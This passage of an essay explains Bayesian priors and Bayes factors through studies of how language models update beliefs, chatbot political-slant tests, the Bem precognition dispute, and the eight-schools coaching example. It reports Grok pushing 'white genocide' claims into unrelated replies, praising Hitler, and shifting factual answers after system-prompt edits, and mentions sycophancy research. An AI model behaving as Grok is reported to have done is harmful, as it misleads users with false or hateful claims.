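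Overconfidence of this kind badly distorts estimates when data are few. For the four towns, the sceptical prior Beta(2, 8) led to an estimate of 0.36. Beta(20, 80) has the same average, 0.20, but counts as a hundred imaginary towns instead of ten, so the same four results raise its estimate only to 0.22. A model with either prior would give 0.20 as its best guess before seeing the results, so asking only for that guess can't reveal how firmly the model holds its view.

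A tester can find that out by asking for a probability without evidence, supplying evidence of known strength, and comparing the change with the one Bayes' rule requires. On a contested question nobody knows the strength of the evidence, so the tester has to ask the model for that too. *BASIL* (2025), a method for studying sycophancy, chatbots' tendency to agree with their users, does this by asking the model for the probability of a claim X, of some evidence E, of E if X is true, of E if X is false, and of X given E. The researchers then use the first four figures to calculate what the last should have been.

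The probabilities a model gives may be inconsistent with each other. Suppose it gives X a probability of 50 per cent, E 40 per cent, and E if X is true 90 per cent. Bayes' rule then puts the probability of X given E at 0.5 × 0.9 / 0.4, or 112.5 per cent, which is impossible. Such a result would mean that the model had no consistent prior on the matter to measure. *BASIL* limits its calculated probabilities to the range from 0 to 1.

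Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, used the probabilities that models assign to pieces of text instead of asking the models for numbers. In one test, the text sets up a conversation about literature and ends with "My favourite author is". The probabilities of "Jane Austen" and "William Shakespeare" as the next words give the prior odds. The researchers then insert a remark that the speaker prefers reading social observers, and see how far the odds move. They also measure how probable the remark is after each author's name, which gives the likelihood ratio. Across 6,460 such cases, the ten models they tabulate moved in the right direction 64 to 76 per cent of the time. Their updates averaged only about 30 to 48 per cent of the size that Bayes' rule required, measured in log odds.

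Updates this small can make a prior look stronger than it is. When a model updates by 48 per cent of the proper amount, evidence that should multiply the odds by 9 multiplies them by about 2.9. A model that began at 1 to 20 on the four towns would end at about 13 per cent instead of 31. Someone who worked backwards from that answer with Bayes' rule, as D'Agostini suggests, would conclude that the model had started at about 1 to 62.

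The models in that study had at most about 15 billion weights and no post-training. Newer models do much better with reasoning, which means writing out intermediate steps before answering. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) invented worlds of fictional proteins that no model could have seen in training. They gave each model the prior, the results so far, and the probability of every experimental result for every protein. Without reasoning, the models' answers soon drifted far from the correct posterior. Recent models came close to it when they used reasoning, and the best of them identified the protein as well as an ideal Bayesian would. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded on a harder version, whose posterior has no exact formula, when it could run its own code.

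Correct updating doesn't settle contested questions. Filbry and colleagues supplied both the prior and the likelihoods, which nobody can do for the causes of a revolution. There, a model has to supply its own, and the more accurately two models update, the more any disagreement between them must come from those assumptions.

The same researchers also found that a model may have no single prior. They took 30 sets of related forecasting questions, many about whether a figure will pass some threshold, and tested whether models followed three rules of probability. Equivalent descriptions of an event should get the same probability, the probabilities of a complete set of mutually exclusive outcomes should add up to 100 per cent, and a narrower event should never be more probable than a wider one that contains it. When they asked each question in a separate chat, almost every combination of model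 and rule produced violations in more than half of the cases. When they asked the questions together in one chat, violations fell to 10 per cent of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one case in 30 for Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model from Google.

Two people who ask the same chatbot about the same issue on the same day may get answers that no single prior could produce. A fair measurement would need to use many separate chats with varied wording and report the spread of the answers as well as their average.

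### Slant in tone and slant in probabilities

People who call a chatbot biased may mean that it sounds like one side, or that it gives one side's factual claims too high a probability. A prior would affect those probabilities, but the best-known tests mostly measure how answers sound.

*Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models*, by Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall, measures political slant by how users perceive it. In the experiment, 10,007 Americans compared anonymous answers from 24 models on 30 political topics, making 180,126 assessments in all (Polarization Research Lab, *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*, 2025). Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models favoured Democratic views. Google's Gemini models seemed the most neutral and OpenAI's the most slanted. Briefly instructing the models to be neutral reduced the perceived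 slant.

The topics tend to involve trade-offs between values, and models told to be neutral expressed more ambivalence, according to the abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *New data on the political slant of AI models* (2025). Westwood, Grimmer and Hall also caution that perceived slant is only one of several things a company might want to measure. Their method is a good way to find out whether users feel that a chatbot treats them fairly, but it can't show whether the chatbot's estimate of, say, a policy's effect on crime is too high.

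OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (October 2025) tested the company's own models on about 500 questions covering 100 topics. Each topic had five versions, ranging from emotionally charged liberal wording to emotionally charged conservative wording. One of the models, GPT-5 thinking, graded the answers from 0 to 1 for five faults: dismissing the user's view, inflaming it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. The GPT-5 models' bias scores were about 30 per cent lower than those of their predecessors. Charged liberal questions produced more biased answers than charged conservative ones.

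OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01 per cent of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. That total includes responses such as recipes and spreadsheet formulas, so the figure is weak evidence about bias in political conversations. OpenAI looks for one-sided framing or emphasis, which it says can appear "even when individual facts are correct". This is reasonable, but a response could give a wrong probability without showing any of the five faults.

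Anthropic's November 2025 test used 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing political perspectives, such as two requests to argue for rival parties' health policies. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the models tested, judged whether the two answers in each pair showed similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. The scores were 97 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96 for Grok 4, 95 for Claude Opus 4.1, 94 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89 for GPT-5 and 66 for Meta's Llama 4. Anthropic lists many limits, including that it tested mostly American politics and only single exchanges.

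To check its grading, Anthropic had other models grade a sample. GPT-5 agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 92 per cent of pairs, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other on only 85 per cent. The grading is therefore consistent, but models trained on much the same text may share the same blind spots. The graders could also disagree about what counts as fair. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports the largest gap between graders for Llama 4, because GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

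Suppose two chatbots are asked whether a rise in the minimum wage cost jobs in a particular city. Each presents both sides at equal length, in neutral terms, without giving an opinion. When the user asks how likely it is that the rise cost jobs, one answers 25 per cent and the other 75. Both chatbots could do well on either company's test, but a city council might make opposite decisions depending on which one it relied on.

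An accurate pair of answers can also look uneven. Anthropic's grader checks whether the paired answers have similarly strong evidence, but on some factual questions the evidence is much stronger on one side. Anthropic wants Claude to stay accurate, and to present several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. But a person or a model has to decide whether a consensus exists, and that decision is itself a judgement about probabilities.

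Independent researchers have come somewhat closer to testing factual judgements. In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) had models classify news articles by political leaning. The models often labelled neutral articles left-leaning, and they recognised "Far Left" articles 19.2 per cent of the time but "Far Right" ones only 2.0 per cent of the time. If those errors carried over to how much a model trusts each source, they would change its beliefs about every story on which the sources disagreed. But an article's leaning is also contested, so the result depends partly on who supplied the reference labels.

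*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) objects to measuring bias at all, because political neutrality has no settled definition from which to measure a deviation. Political scientists instead measure ideology by the pattern of positions that someone expresses. The objection is persuasive for questions about what governments should do. But answers to factual questions can, at least in principle, be judged against the truth, so a probability can be too high even if nobody agrees on what neutral would be. Despite the lack of an agreed definition, President Trump has ordered that chatbots from companies that do business with the US government be free of political bias, according to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025).

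### What changed when xAI rewrote Grok's instructions

One case did involve a factual answer. In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's AI company xAI, began bringing up the claim of a "white genocide" in South Africa in public replies to users of his social network X, even on unrelated subjects such as baseball statistics. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025) quotes a statement in which xAI blamed "an unauthorized modification" to the prompt that had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic.

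xAI itself made the July changes to Grok's instructions. It had earlier told Grok not to defer automatically to mainstream authority or media. The new instructions told Grok to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and not to avoid "politically incorrect" viewpoints if it could substantiate them, according to the Fortune report *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025).

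The New York Times later measured the effect by putting 41 political questions to Grok under xAI's successive system prompts, as The Decoder reports in *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. The questions came from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. One was whether the political left or right had been more violent since 2016. Under the 16 May prompt, Grok replied that it couldn't answer "without neutral statistics". In June, after Grok told a user that right-wing violence tended to be more deadly, Musk complained that it was "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix. Under the 6 July prompt, Grok answered that data since 2016 linked the left with more violent incidents.

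The reporters had changed the instructions, but the history of political violence was the same. An instruction to treat media viewpoints as biased works much like a lower estimate of the newspapers' reliability in the example of the soldiers, where changing that estimate could make a probable claim improbable.

Grok may have moved from a refusal to a claim because the new instructions made it more willing to answer, without changing the underlying probability. The two claims about violence also concern different things, since one side could cause more deaths and the other more incidents. The Times recorded Grok's answers but not its probabilities, so its test can't distinguish between these explanations.

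xAI's added instructions didn't fully control Grok's answers. FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) reports that by 11 July, more than half of the answers had moved right, especially on the government and the economy, but about a third had moved left, mostly on social issues. A version that xAI sells to businesses without the added instructions gave answers closer to ChatGPT's and Gemini's. Much of the public Grok's slant therefore seems to have come from a few sentences that xAI could rewrite overnight.

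Those sentences could also have effects their writers didn't intend. On 8 July Grok praised Hitler in public posts. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that the team blamed an update that restored discarded instructions for 16 hours. The programmer Simon Willison pointed out that a sentence xAI blamed was missing from the prompts the company had published, so outsiders who had read them could not have known about it.

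### Forecasts that can be scored

Some political questions are eventually answered, so anyone can check the probabilities a model gave. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events. It uses a version of the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, so lower is better. A 70 per cent forecast for an event that happens scores 0.3², or 0.09.

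The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reported that superforecasters led the best models by 0.017, and the institute expected the gap to close around November 2026. Its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026 the institute could no longer statistically distinguish several systems from the superforecasters. The best came from Cassi AI, and others came from xAI and Google DeepMind. These systems combine a language model with searches, sub-questions and several rounds of forecasting, so a chatbot answering in one go wouldn't have the same accuracy. On questions from prediction platforms, which often concern one-off events, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast.

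The claim of parity has some weaknesses, several of which the institute acknowledges. It last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it has to compare people and machines that answered different questions. Good Judgment, a superforecasting company with an interest in the result, adds in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that many questions are about weather, sport and finance, where access to data matters more than judgement. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses, concludes that nobody has yet tested such claims rigorously enough to rule out statistical noise or leakage, in which a system finds the outcome in material produced after the event. Forecasts time-stamped before the event would rule out leakage.

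The objection in *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) matters more for anyone interested in priors. On the prediction-platform questions, ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price. Dominus found that 442 of the forecasters with enough settled questions scored worse than that price, and that none beat it after correcting for the number of forecasters tested (527). Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close. A system can do well on these questions by staying near the price, but its score then depends mainly on what the crowd already believed.

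Even so, accuracy on many settled political questions is some evidence that a model has sensible base rates and doesn't systematically favour the outcomes one party hopes for. A system that gave absurd probabilities about elections and ceasefires would score badly, and its developers would find out. If two theories imply different forecasts for the next ten cases, those cases can help to settle the dispute between them.

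On many contested questions, forecasting accuracy can't show which model's assumptions are right. Suppose one model assumes that sanctions shorten wars, and another assumes that governments impose sanctions mostly on countries whose wars are about to end anyway. Both might give a 70 per cent chance that a war now under sanctions will end within a year. Both would then get a Brier score of 0.09 if it does and 0.49 if it doesn't. Even thousands of such forecasts wouldn't show whether sanctions work, because the outcomes are equally probable under either assumption. Testing the assumptions would require cases where a government imposed sanctions for reasons unrelated to the course of the war, and there may be very few of those.

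Developers can improve a model's forecasts by comparing them with outcomes, but they have no outcome to compare with its account of why a revolution began. The training text, the raters and the system prompt shape that account instead. A model could become very good at questions whose outcomes can be checked while its answers to the others still reflected those influences.

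## The ESP experiments of 2011: same data, opposite verdicts

In 2011, two groups of researchers applied their priors to the same nine experiments and reached opposite conclusions about whether people can sense the future. Both groups published their priors, whereas nobody can look up the prior inside a language model.

*Feeling the Future* (Bem, 2011) reports experiments on more than 1,000 people by Daryl Bem, a social psychologist at Cornell University. He was looking for psi, the parapsychologists' term for transfers of information that no known mechanism explains. He took familiar psychological effects and reversed the order of events. For example, rehearsing a list of words helps people recall it later, so he tested whether people recall words better if they rehearse them after the memory test. In Experiment 1, 100 people guessed which of two curtains on a screen hid a picture before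 the computer had chosen the curtain. When the picture was erotic, they were right 53.1 per cent of the time.

Bem judged his results by p-values. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there is no effect. Psychologists usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05, and eight of the nine experiments met that standard.

### Two priors for the size of an effect

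Wagenmakers, Wetzels and colleagues (2011) replied in the same journal with *Why Psychologists Must Change the Way They Analyze Their Data*. They suspected that Bem had gone looking for patterns, since Experiment 1 also used neutral, negative, positive and romantic pictures and only the erotic ones gave a result. They also thought precognition very improbable from the start, noting that casinos make profits. A roulette player who could foresee the colour 53.1 per cent of the time, starting with 100 euros and betting 10 at a time, would have a 48.6 per cent chance of reaching a million before going broke.

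A Bayesian test of precognition needs two priors. The first is the probability that precognition exists. Wagenmakers and colleagues set it at 10⁻²⁰ for illustration, and even a result 19 times as probable with precognition as without it would raise that probability only to about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹. The second prior describes how large the effect would be if precognition existed, and the two sides disagreed about this one.

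The second prior is needed to calculate the Bayes factor, which is the ratio of two theories' likelihoods, each averaged over that theory's unknown quantities. The theory that there is no precognition has no unknown quantity here, because it sets the effect at exactly zero. The rival theory needs a probability for each possible effect size, and its likelihood is the average over those sizes, weighted by their probabilities. People who disagree strongly about whether psi exists can use the same Bayes factor if they agree on these probabilities.

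Psychologists often measure an effect in units of the spread between individuals, and by convention 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. Wagenmakers and colleagues used a default prior for the effect size, the standard Cauchy distribution, a bell-like curve with very long tails. This prior is meant to represent a lack of knowledge about the effect size. They said they did not feel qualified to assume anything more specific on so contentious a subject. Of Bem's ten main tests, one gave what they called substantial evidence for precognition, three gave substantial evidence against it, and six gave little evidence either way.

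Bem then defended his conclusion with two statisticians, Utts and Johnson, in *Must Psychologists Change the Way They Analyze Their Data?* They called the default prior "wildly unrealistic" because it gives a probability of 57 per cent to effects of 0.8 or more and 6 per cent to effects above 10. If psi were that strong, they argued, nobody would be debating it. They said that effects in psychology typically run from 0.2 to 0.3, and that earlier studies had averaged 0.18 for telepathy and 0.28 for "presentiment". So they used a normal distribution centred on zero, with a 90 per cent probability that the effect lies between -0.5 and 0.5.

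| | Default prior (Wagenmakers and colleagues) | Small-effects prior (Bem and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of an effect of 0.8 or more | 57% | about 1% |
| Bayes factor for precognition, Experiment 1 | 1.64 | 4.94 |
| Experiment 7 (the weakest) | 0.13 | 0.50 |
| Experiment 9 (the strongest) | 5.88 | 10.12 |
| All nine multiplied together | 0.632 | 13,669 |

In a typical experiment, the small-effects prior made the evidence for precognition look about three times as strong. Over nine experiments, these differences multiply to a factor of more than 20,000. Wagenmakers and colleagues had said that their conclusion held under a wide range of other priors, but Bem and colleagues replied that these were all wide Cauchy distributions. A Cauchy distribution as narrow as Bem and colleagues' own prior gave a combined Bayes factor of 1,964 for precognition.

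Bem and colleagues had the better argument about the width of the prior. The casino example itself implies that psi, if it exists, is either weak or absent from casinos, and a prior that puts most of its weight on large effects is an odd way to represent a weak one. Wagenmakers and colleagues also recommended tests that are "conservative rather than liberal" for controversial claims. A sceptic who lets that caution shape the effect-size prior and then applies prior odds of 10⁻²⁰ counts the same doubt twice.

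Both sides could still have been more careful. *Why Bayesian Psychologists Should Change the Way They Use the Bayes Factor*, a later article prompted by the dispute, criticizes psychologists for not turning what they know into priors, and for instead using defaults that give poorly calibrated results.

The last row of the table also assumes that each experiment has its own effect size, drawn afresh from the prior, because it multiplies the nine Bayes factors. The penalty for a wide prior therefore applies nine times. If all nine experiments share one effect size, each experiment should narrow the prior for the next, and the penalty applies only once. This can matter more than the choice between the two priors. Suppose nine experiments with 100 people each are all only just significant, and the prior has width 1. Under the formula in the next part, multiplying the nine Bayes factors favours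 no effect by about 39 to 1, while pooling all 900 people favours an effect by about a million to one.

### Why a wide prior favours "no effect"

A simplified version of the test shows where the penalty comes from. Suppose *n* people each give a measurement, the measurements have a known standard deviation σ, and their average lies *z* standard errors from zero. If there is an effect, the prior on its size is normal and centred on zero, with a width (standard deviation) of τ.

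If there is no effect, the average should fall close to zero, with a standard deviation of σ/√*n*. If there is one, the average could fall anywhere the prior allows, and its variance is τ² + σ²/*n*. Each theory therefore predicts a bell curve for the average, and the Bayes factor is the height of one curve divided by the height of the other at the point where the average actually fell. Written as the support for no effect, it is

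BF₀₁ = √(1 + *n*τ²/σ²) × exp(−(*z*²/2) × *n*τ²/(σ² + *n*τ²))

The square root is the penalty for width. The total probability under a curve is 1, so a curve that covers a wide range has to be low everywhere, and a theory compatible with almost any result gives little probability to the one that occurred. The exponential term measures how badly "no effect" fits the data, and it has a lower limit for a given *z*.

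The following figures take σ = 1 and *z* = 1.96, which gives a p-value of 0.05 in every row.

| People | Prior width τ | BF₀₁ | Probability of no effect, starting from even odds | Estimated effect, if there is one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.2 | 0.48 | 32% | 0.157 |
| 100 | 1 | 1.5 | 60% | 0.194 |
| 100 | 10 | 14.7 | 94% | 0.196 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 14.7 | 94% | 0.0196 |

With 100 people, widening the prior changes the result from mildly favouring an effect to strongly favouring no effect. The estimated effect size barely differs between the second and third rows.

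Wagenmakers and colleagues were right, whatever the choice of τ, that a p-value just below 0.05 is weak evidence for an effect. For a result with *z* = 1.96 and 100 people, the normal prior centred on zero that most favours an effect has a width of about 0.17. It gives odds of only 2.1 to 1, far below the 19 to 1 that a p-value of 0.05 may seem to imply. Wagenmakers still held this view of p-values in *Yes, Psychologists Must Change the Way They Analyze Their Data*, a later post on his group's blog, Bayesian Spectacles. The post also released a rebuttal to Bem and colleagues that his group had never submitted to a journal.

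### The Jeffreys–Lindley paradox

In the last row of the table, the prior width is back to 1 and only the number of people has changed. The p-value is still 0.05, so a psychologist using the usual threshold would report a significant effect. The Bayesian who started from even odds puts the probability of no effect at 94 per cent. With a million people and the same p-value, the Bayes factor would be about 147 in favour of no effect.

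The average needed for *z* = 1.96 gets smaller as the sample grows. With 10,000 people it is 0.0196, which is unlikely if the true effect is zero but far less likely if the effect could be anything up to 1 or 2.

Jeffreys had noticed in *Theory of Probability*, first published in 1939, that his tests and p-values could give opposite verdicts in large samples, though he expected such cases to be rare. He thought "no effect" should have a substantial probability of its own, because scientific laws often imply that some quantity is exactly zero. A prior spread smoothly over all values gives any exact value a probability of zero, which no data can raise. He also thought scientists should add an adjustable quantity to a theory only when the data support it.

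The British statistician Dennis Lindley presented the conflict as a paradox in 1957. He showed that for any significance level and any nonzero prior probability of no effect, there is a sample size at which a result can be significant and the probability of no effect, after the result, can still be 95 per cent. He took this as a criticism of fixed significance levels, since the same 5 per cent level means different things in samples of 100 and 10,000.

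Bem and colleagues instead blamed the paradox on wide priors, and quoted a textbook that Johnson co-wrote: "if you pick a stupid prior, you can get a stupid posterior". *Why Psychologists Should Not Change The Way They Analyze Their Data* (2015), a defense of the p-value from Replication Index, also blames the default prior.

Frequentists, who define probability as a long-run frequency and judge a method by how often it goes wrong, can make the complaint precise. Suppose the true effect is 0.02 and an experiment has 10,000 people. With τ = 1, the Bayes factor favours an effect only when *z* is beyond about 3.04, so in about 85 per cent of experiments it would favour "no effect" even though there is one. A Bayesian can correctly answer that a prior of width 1 makes such a small effect unlikely, but the argument is then about the choice of τ again. Trotta repeats the physicist Louis Lyons's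 remark that Bayesians answer the question everyone cares about "by using assumptions no-one believes", while frequentists apply faultless logic to a question that interests nobody. A 6 per cent chance of an effect above 10 seems a fair example of such an assumption.

### Why more data don't remove the dependence

In ordinary estimation, as with the four towns, plentiful data make the choice of prior unimportant. Any reasonably smooth prior is nearly flat over the narrow range that the data leave open, so it multiplies the likelihood of every value in that range by nearly the same factor. That factor cancels when the analyst scales the posterior probabilities to add up to 1.

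The Bayes factor compares the totals before that step, so the height of the prior doesn't cancel. Doubling the prior's width τ halves its height near zero, which in a large sample doubles BF₀₁. With 10,000 people and *z* = 1.96, BF₀₁ is 14.7 for a prior of width 1 and 147 for a prior of width 10. Adding more people doesn't change this tenfold gap.

The two analysts may still come to agree as the evidence grows. If the true effect is 0.2, a typical experiment with 1,000 people gives a *z* of about 6.3, and the evidence then favours an effect by more than a million to one under both priors, although the ratio is ten times larger under one than the other. The width of the prior matters most when the effect is small or absent and the data are moderate, as in the dispute about psi and many others in social science.

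In a 1957 comment on Lindley's paper, M. S. Bartlett pointed out that the answer depends on how widely the prior is spread. As τ grows without limit, so does BF₀₁, whatever the data. An infinitely wide prior would therefore favour "no effect" even if every participant guessed every picture correctly. Such priors do little harm in estimation, but they predetermine the result of a test of whether an effect exists.

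Bengio and colleagues want the prior of Scientist AI to be broad as well as neutral. Breadth is a sensible precaution against leaving out the truth, but when the question is whether an effect exists, a theory that allows for a wider range of effects is penalised for it. A user who asks whether a minimum wage has any effect on jobs could get a different answer from a system with a broader prior, though the two systems might give nearly the same estimate of how many jobs are lost. A city council usually needs to know the size of the effect, and asking for that avoids much of the problem. The question of existence is harder to avoid for psi, where an effect of exactly zero is a serious possibility.

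### An experiment designed by believers and sceptics

Neither of the 2011 analyses gave any weight to a third possibility, that Bem's results came from the way psychologists collected, selected and published data. If flexible analysis can produce a 53.1 per cent success rate without psi, the result does little to distinguish the two, and a narrower prior on the effect size doesn't help. Bem and colleagues objected to the charge that the studies were exploratory, pointing out that four of the nine experiments were replications of others in the set, but no calculation on the existing data was likely to settle the dispute.

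Wagenmakers and colleagues had asked for an "adversarial collaboration" between psi researchers and sceptics. They had also calculated that about 2,000 participants performing as well as those in Experiment 1 would overcome even a prior of 10⁻²⁰.

The Transparent Psi Project carried out a study of about that size. *Raising the value of research studies in psychological science* (Kekecs, Palfi and colleagues, 2023) describes how 29 experts, 15 proponents of the psi interpretation of Bem's results and 14 opponents, agreed on the method before any data came in. The researchers repeated Experiment 1 with plans registered in advance, trained the experimenters on video, sent each result straight to a public archive and had outside auditors check the work.

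The panel didn't have to agree on a single prior. The plan used four tests, one of them frequentist and the other three Bayesian with different priors for the success rate under psi:

- a uniform prior, spread evenly from 50 to 100 per cent;
- the small-effects prior of Bem and colleagues, converted so that 90 per cent of its probability lay between 50 and 71.2 per cent;
- a replication prior based on Bem's own data, concentrated around 53.1 per cent.

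The project would announce a conclusion only if all four tests supported the same one, and each Bayesian test needed a Bayes factor of at least 25. If the tests still disagreed after 136,080 trials with erotic pictures, the project would report the evidence as inconclusive.

At the earliest permitted stopping point, all three Bayes factors exceeded 25 in favour of chance. The 2,115 participants, at ten laboratories, had guessed correctly in 49.89 per cent of 37,836 trials. Calculated from the published totals, the Bayes factors are roughly 210 for the uniform prior, 70 for the small-effects prior and 180 for the replication prior. The choice of prior therefore still made up to about a threefold difference to the Bayes factor, but it no longer changed the verdict. Someone who started at even odds would now give psi, in this experiment, a probability of between about 0.5 and 1.4 per cent.

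The study could have missed a very small effect. Kekecs and colleagues calculated that if the true success rate were 50.2 per cent or lower, they would find support for chance more than half the time. Most of the laboratory leaders also had little belief in the paranormal, and some parapsychologists think an experimenter's attitude can affect the result. The panel had discussed that possibility in advance, so it is harder to raise it only after a disappointing result.

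Walleczek, von Stillfried and colleagues (2025), in *Metascientific replication project with the advanced meta-experimental protocol*, repeated the experiment on a larger scale with much the same procedures, running three studies with 26,483 participants in all. The first found no precognition, but there was a hint that people did slightly worse than chance. The second set out to confirm the hint and did, with a success rate of 49.65 per cent in 127,000 trials and a p-value of 0.013. But, much as in Lindley's paradox, that result is six or seven times as probable if people are only guessing as it is under a prior spread evenly over all rates below 50 per cent. In the third study, with 217,800 trials, the rate was 50.07 per cent. Walleczek and colleagues think a statistical false positive is the more plausible explanation of the second study's result, though they say its source remains to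 be identified.

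## Eight school coaching programmes: taking the prior from similar cases

In the dispute over Bem's experiments, each side had to choose a prior for the size of an effect. When researchers have several similar cases, they can estimate much of that prior from the cases themselves. In the best-known example, *Estimation in Parallel Randomized Experiments* (Rubin, 1981) analyses coaching for the SAT, an American college admission test scored from 200 to 800. Eight schools each ran a coaching programme and tested it with a randomised experiment.

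School A measured a gain of 28 points, with a standard error of 15. The other seven schools mostly measured much smaller gains, so A's result was probably partly luck. Giving every school the overall average of 7.7 would assume that all eight programmes work equally well, which rules out in advance the possibility that A's programme is better.

Hierarchical pooling is a compromise between these. It treats the true effects of the eight programmes as draws from one bell curve, with an unknown centre μ and an unknown standard deviation τ. If τ is small, the programmes are all about equally good. The analyst estimates μ and τ from all eight results and uses the fitted curve as the prior for each school. Statisticians call this empirical Bayes when the analyst uses a single best estimate of each. In a fully Bayesian version, the analyst also puts a prior on μ and τ and averages over their possible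 values.

To estimate μ, the analyst averages the eight results, weighting each by one over its squared standard error so that precise experiments count for more. If τ is close to zero, this gives 7.7. For a school with standard error σ, the pooled estimate is then

pooled estimate = μ + (τ² / (τ² + σ²)) × (measured effect − μ)

The fraction is the weight on the school's own result, and the pull towards μ is called shrinkage. For school A with τ = 5, the weight is 25/250, or 0.1, so the estimate is 7.7 + 0.1 × 20.3, or 9.7. With τ = 15, the weight is 225/450, or 0.5, and the estimate is 17.9. The table uses μ = 7.7 throughout, although the best estimate of μ rises to about 8.3 if τ is 15.

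| School | Measured effect | Standard error | Pooled, τ = 5 | Pooled, τ = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 28 | 15 | 9.7 | 17.9 |
| B | 8 | 10 | 7.8 | 7.9 |
| C | −3 | 16 | 6.7 | 2.7 |
| D | 7 | 11 | 7.6 | 7.2 |
| E | −1 | 9 | 5.6 | 1.3 |
| F | 1 | 11 | 6.6 | 3.3 |
| G | 18 | 10 | 9.8 | 14.8 |
| H | 12 | 18 | 8.0 | 9.5 |

School G's effect was 10 points smaller than A's but was measured more precisely, and with τ = 5 the estimated effects for the two schools are almost equal. A head teacher deciding whether to copy A's programme would therefore want to know τ.

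### The prior returns one level up

Results from eight schools provide little information about τ. If all the programmes had exactly the same effect, chance alone would spread the results at least this widely about 70 per cent of the time. The simplest empirical Bayes estimate of τ is therefore zero, which would give every school an estimated effect of 7.7. But hardly anyone would believe that eight programmes work exactly equally well, and the data are also consistent with differences between them. Allowing for uncertainty about μ, the eight results are about 1.25 times as probable if τ is 0 as if it is 5, 2.5 times as probable as if it is 10, and 6.6 times as probable as if it is 15. Someone who initially thought a τ of 15 was ten times as likely as a τ of 5 would still think it about twice as likely after seeing the results.

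Even if testing more pupils made the measurements perfect, the analyst would still have only eight effects from which to estimate how much coaching programmes vary in general, and that estimate could easily be wrong by a quarter.

So the analyst needs a prior on τ. *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models* (Gelman, 2006) compared three on Rubin's data, all meant to be uninformative. Under a uniform prior on τ, the posterior mostly covered values below 20. The other two were inverse-gamma priors on τ², a type many statisticians liked for its convenient mathematics. With both settings at 1, the prior puts most of its probability on values of τ between 0.5 and 5, and the posterior closely resembled it. With settings of 0.001, which popular software used in its examples, the posterior was concentrated even closer to zero. School A's estimate is about 11 under the uniform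 prior and about 8 under the inverse-gamma prior with settings of 1.

Gelman recommended the uniform prior unless there are fewer than about five groups. With only one or two groups, it leads to no pooling, whatever the results. When he kept only the first three schools, it left a long tail of unrealistically large values of τ, so he replaced it with a half-Cauchy prior, the positive half of the long-tailed curve that Wagenmakers and colleagues used for psi. He set its scale to 25 because he expected τ to be somewhat smaller than that.

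Even experts have changed their default priors. In 2017 Gelman and colleagues pointed out that a half-Cauchy prior with a scale of 1 puts about 1.2 per cent probability on values of τ above 50, which is unrealistic in a sensibly scaled problem. According to the blog post *How about zero-excluding priors for hierarchical variance parameters to improve computation* (2018), Gelman by then favoured a half-normal prior, which has a much shorter tail.

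These choices matter most when there are very few cases. *Bounds for the weight of external data in shrinkage estimation* (2020) describes two trials that measured the risk of metabolic acidosis, a build-up of acid in the body. With one prior on τ, a trial's own result gets at least 72.5 per cent of the weight in its pooled estimate, however much the two trials agree. Doubling the width of the prior raises that minimum to 78.7 per cent.

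### Why pooling usually helps

A result from 1961 gives even people who distrust priors a strong reason to pool. Suppose someone measures *k* unrelated quantities, each with a standard error of 1. The expected total squared error of the measurements is *k*. Willard James and Charles Stein considered a rule that moves each measurement towards a guess at the true value by the fraction (*k* − 2)/*S*. Here *S* is the sum of the squared distances between the measurements and the guesses. If the guesses are poor, *S* is large and the measurements move only slightly.

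They proved that with three or more quantities, this rule has a lower expected total error than the raw measurements, whatever the true values are. If all the guesses are exactly right, the rule's expected total error is 2 however many quantities there are, compared with 18 for the raw measurements of 18 quantities. The rule works because random error tends to push measurements further from the guesses than the true values are, and several measurements together show roughly how much of that distance is error. If the guesses are far off, the rule is only slightly better than the raw measurements.

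Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, tested a version of the rule on baseball. They used the batting averages of 18 players after their first 45 at-bats of the 1970 season to predict each player's average for the rest of it. Their version moved each player's average about 79 per cent of the way towards the group's average. Compared with using the early averages unchanged, this cut the total squared error from 17.56 to 5.01 on the scale they used, and gave a better prediction for 15 of the 18 players.

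For Roberto Clemente, whom Efron and Morris included because he was an unusually good hitter, the rule was slightly less accurate than his average so far. He had hit .400, the rule predicted .290, and he went on to hit .346. Stein's result is about the total error, so the rule can do worse for an individual player. Efron and Morris therefore also tried limiting how far the rule could move a player from his own record. One such limit raised Clemente's prediction to .334 and reduced the total error further.

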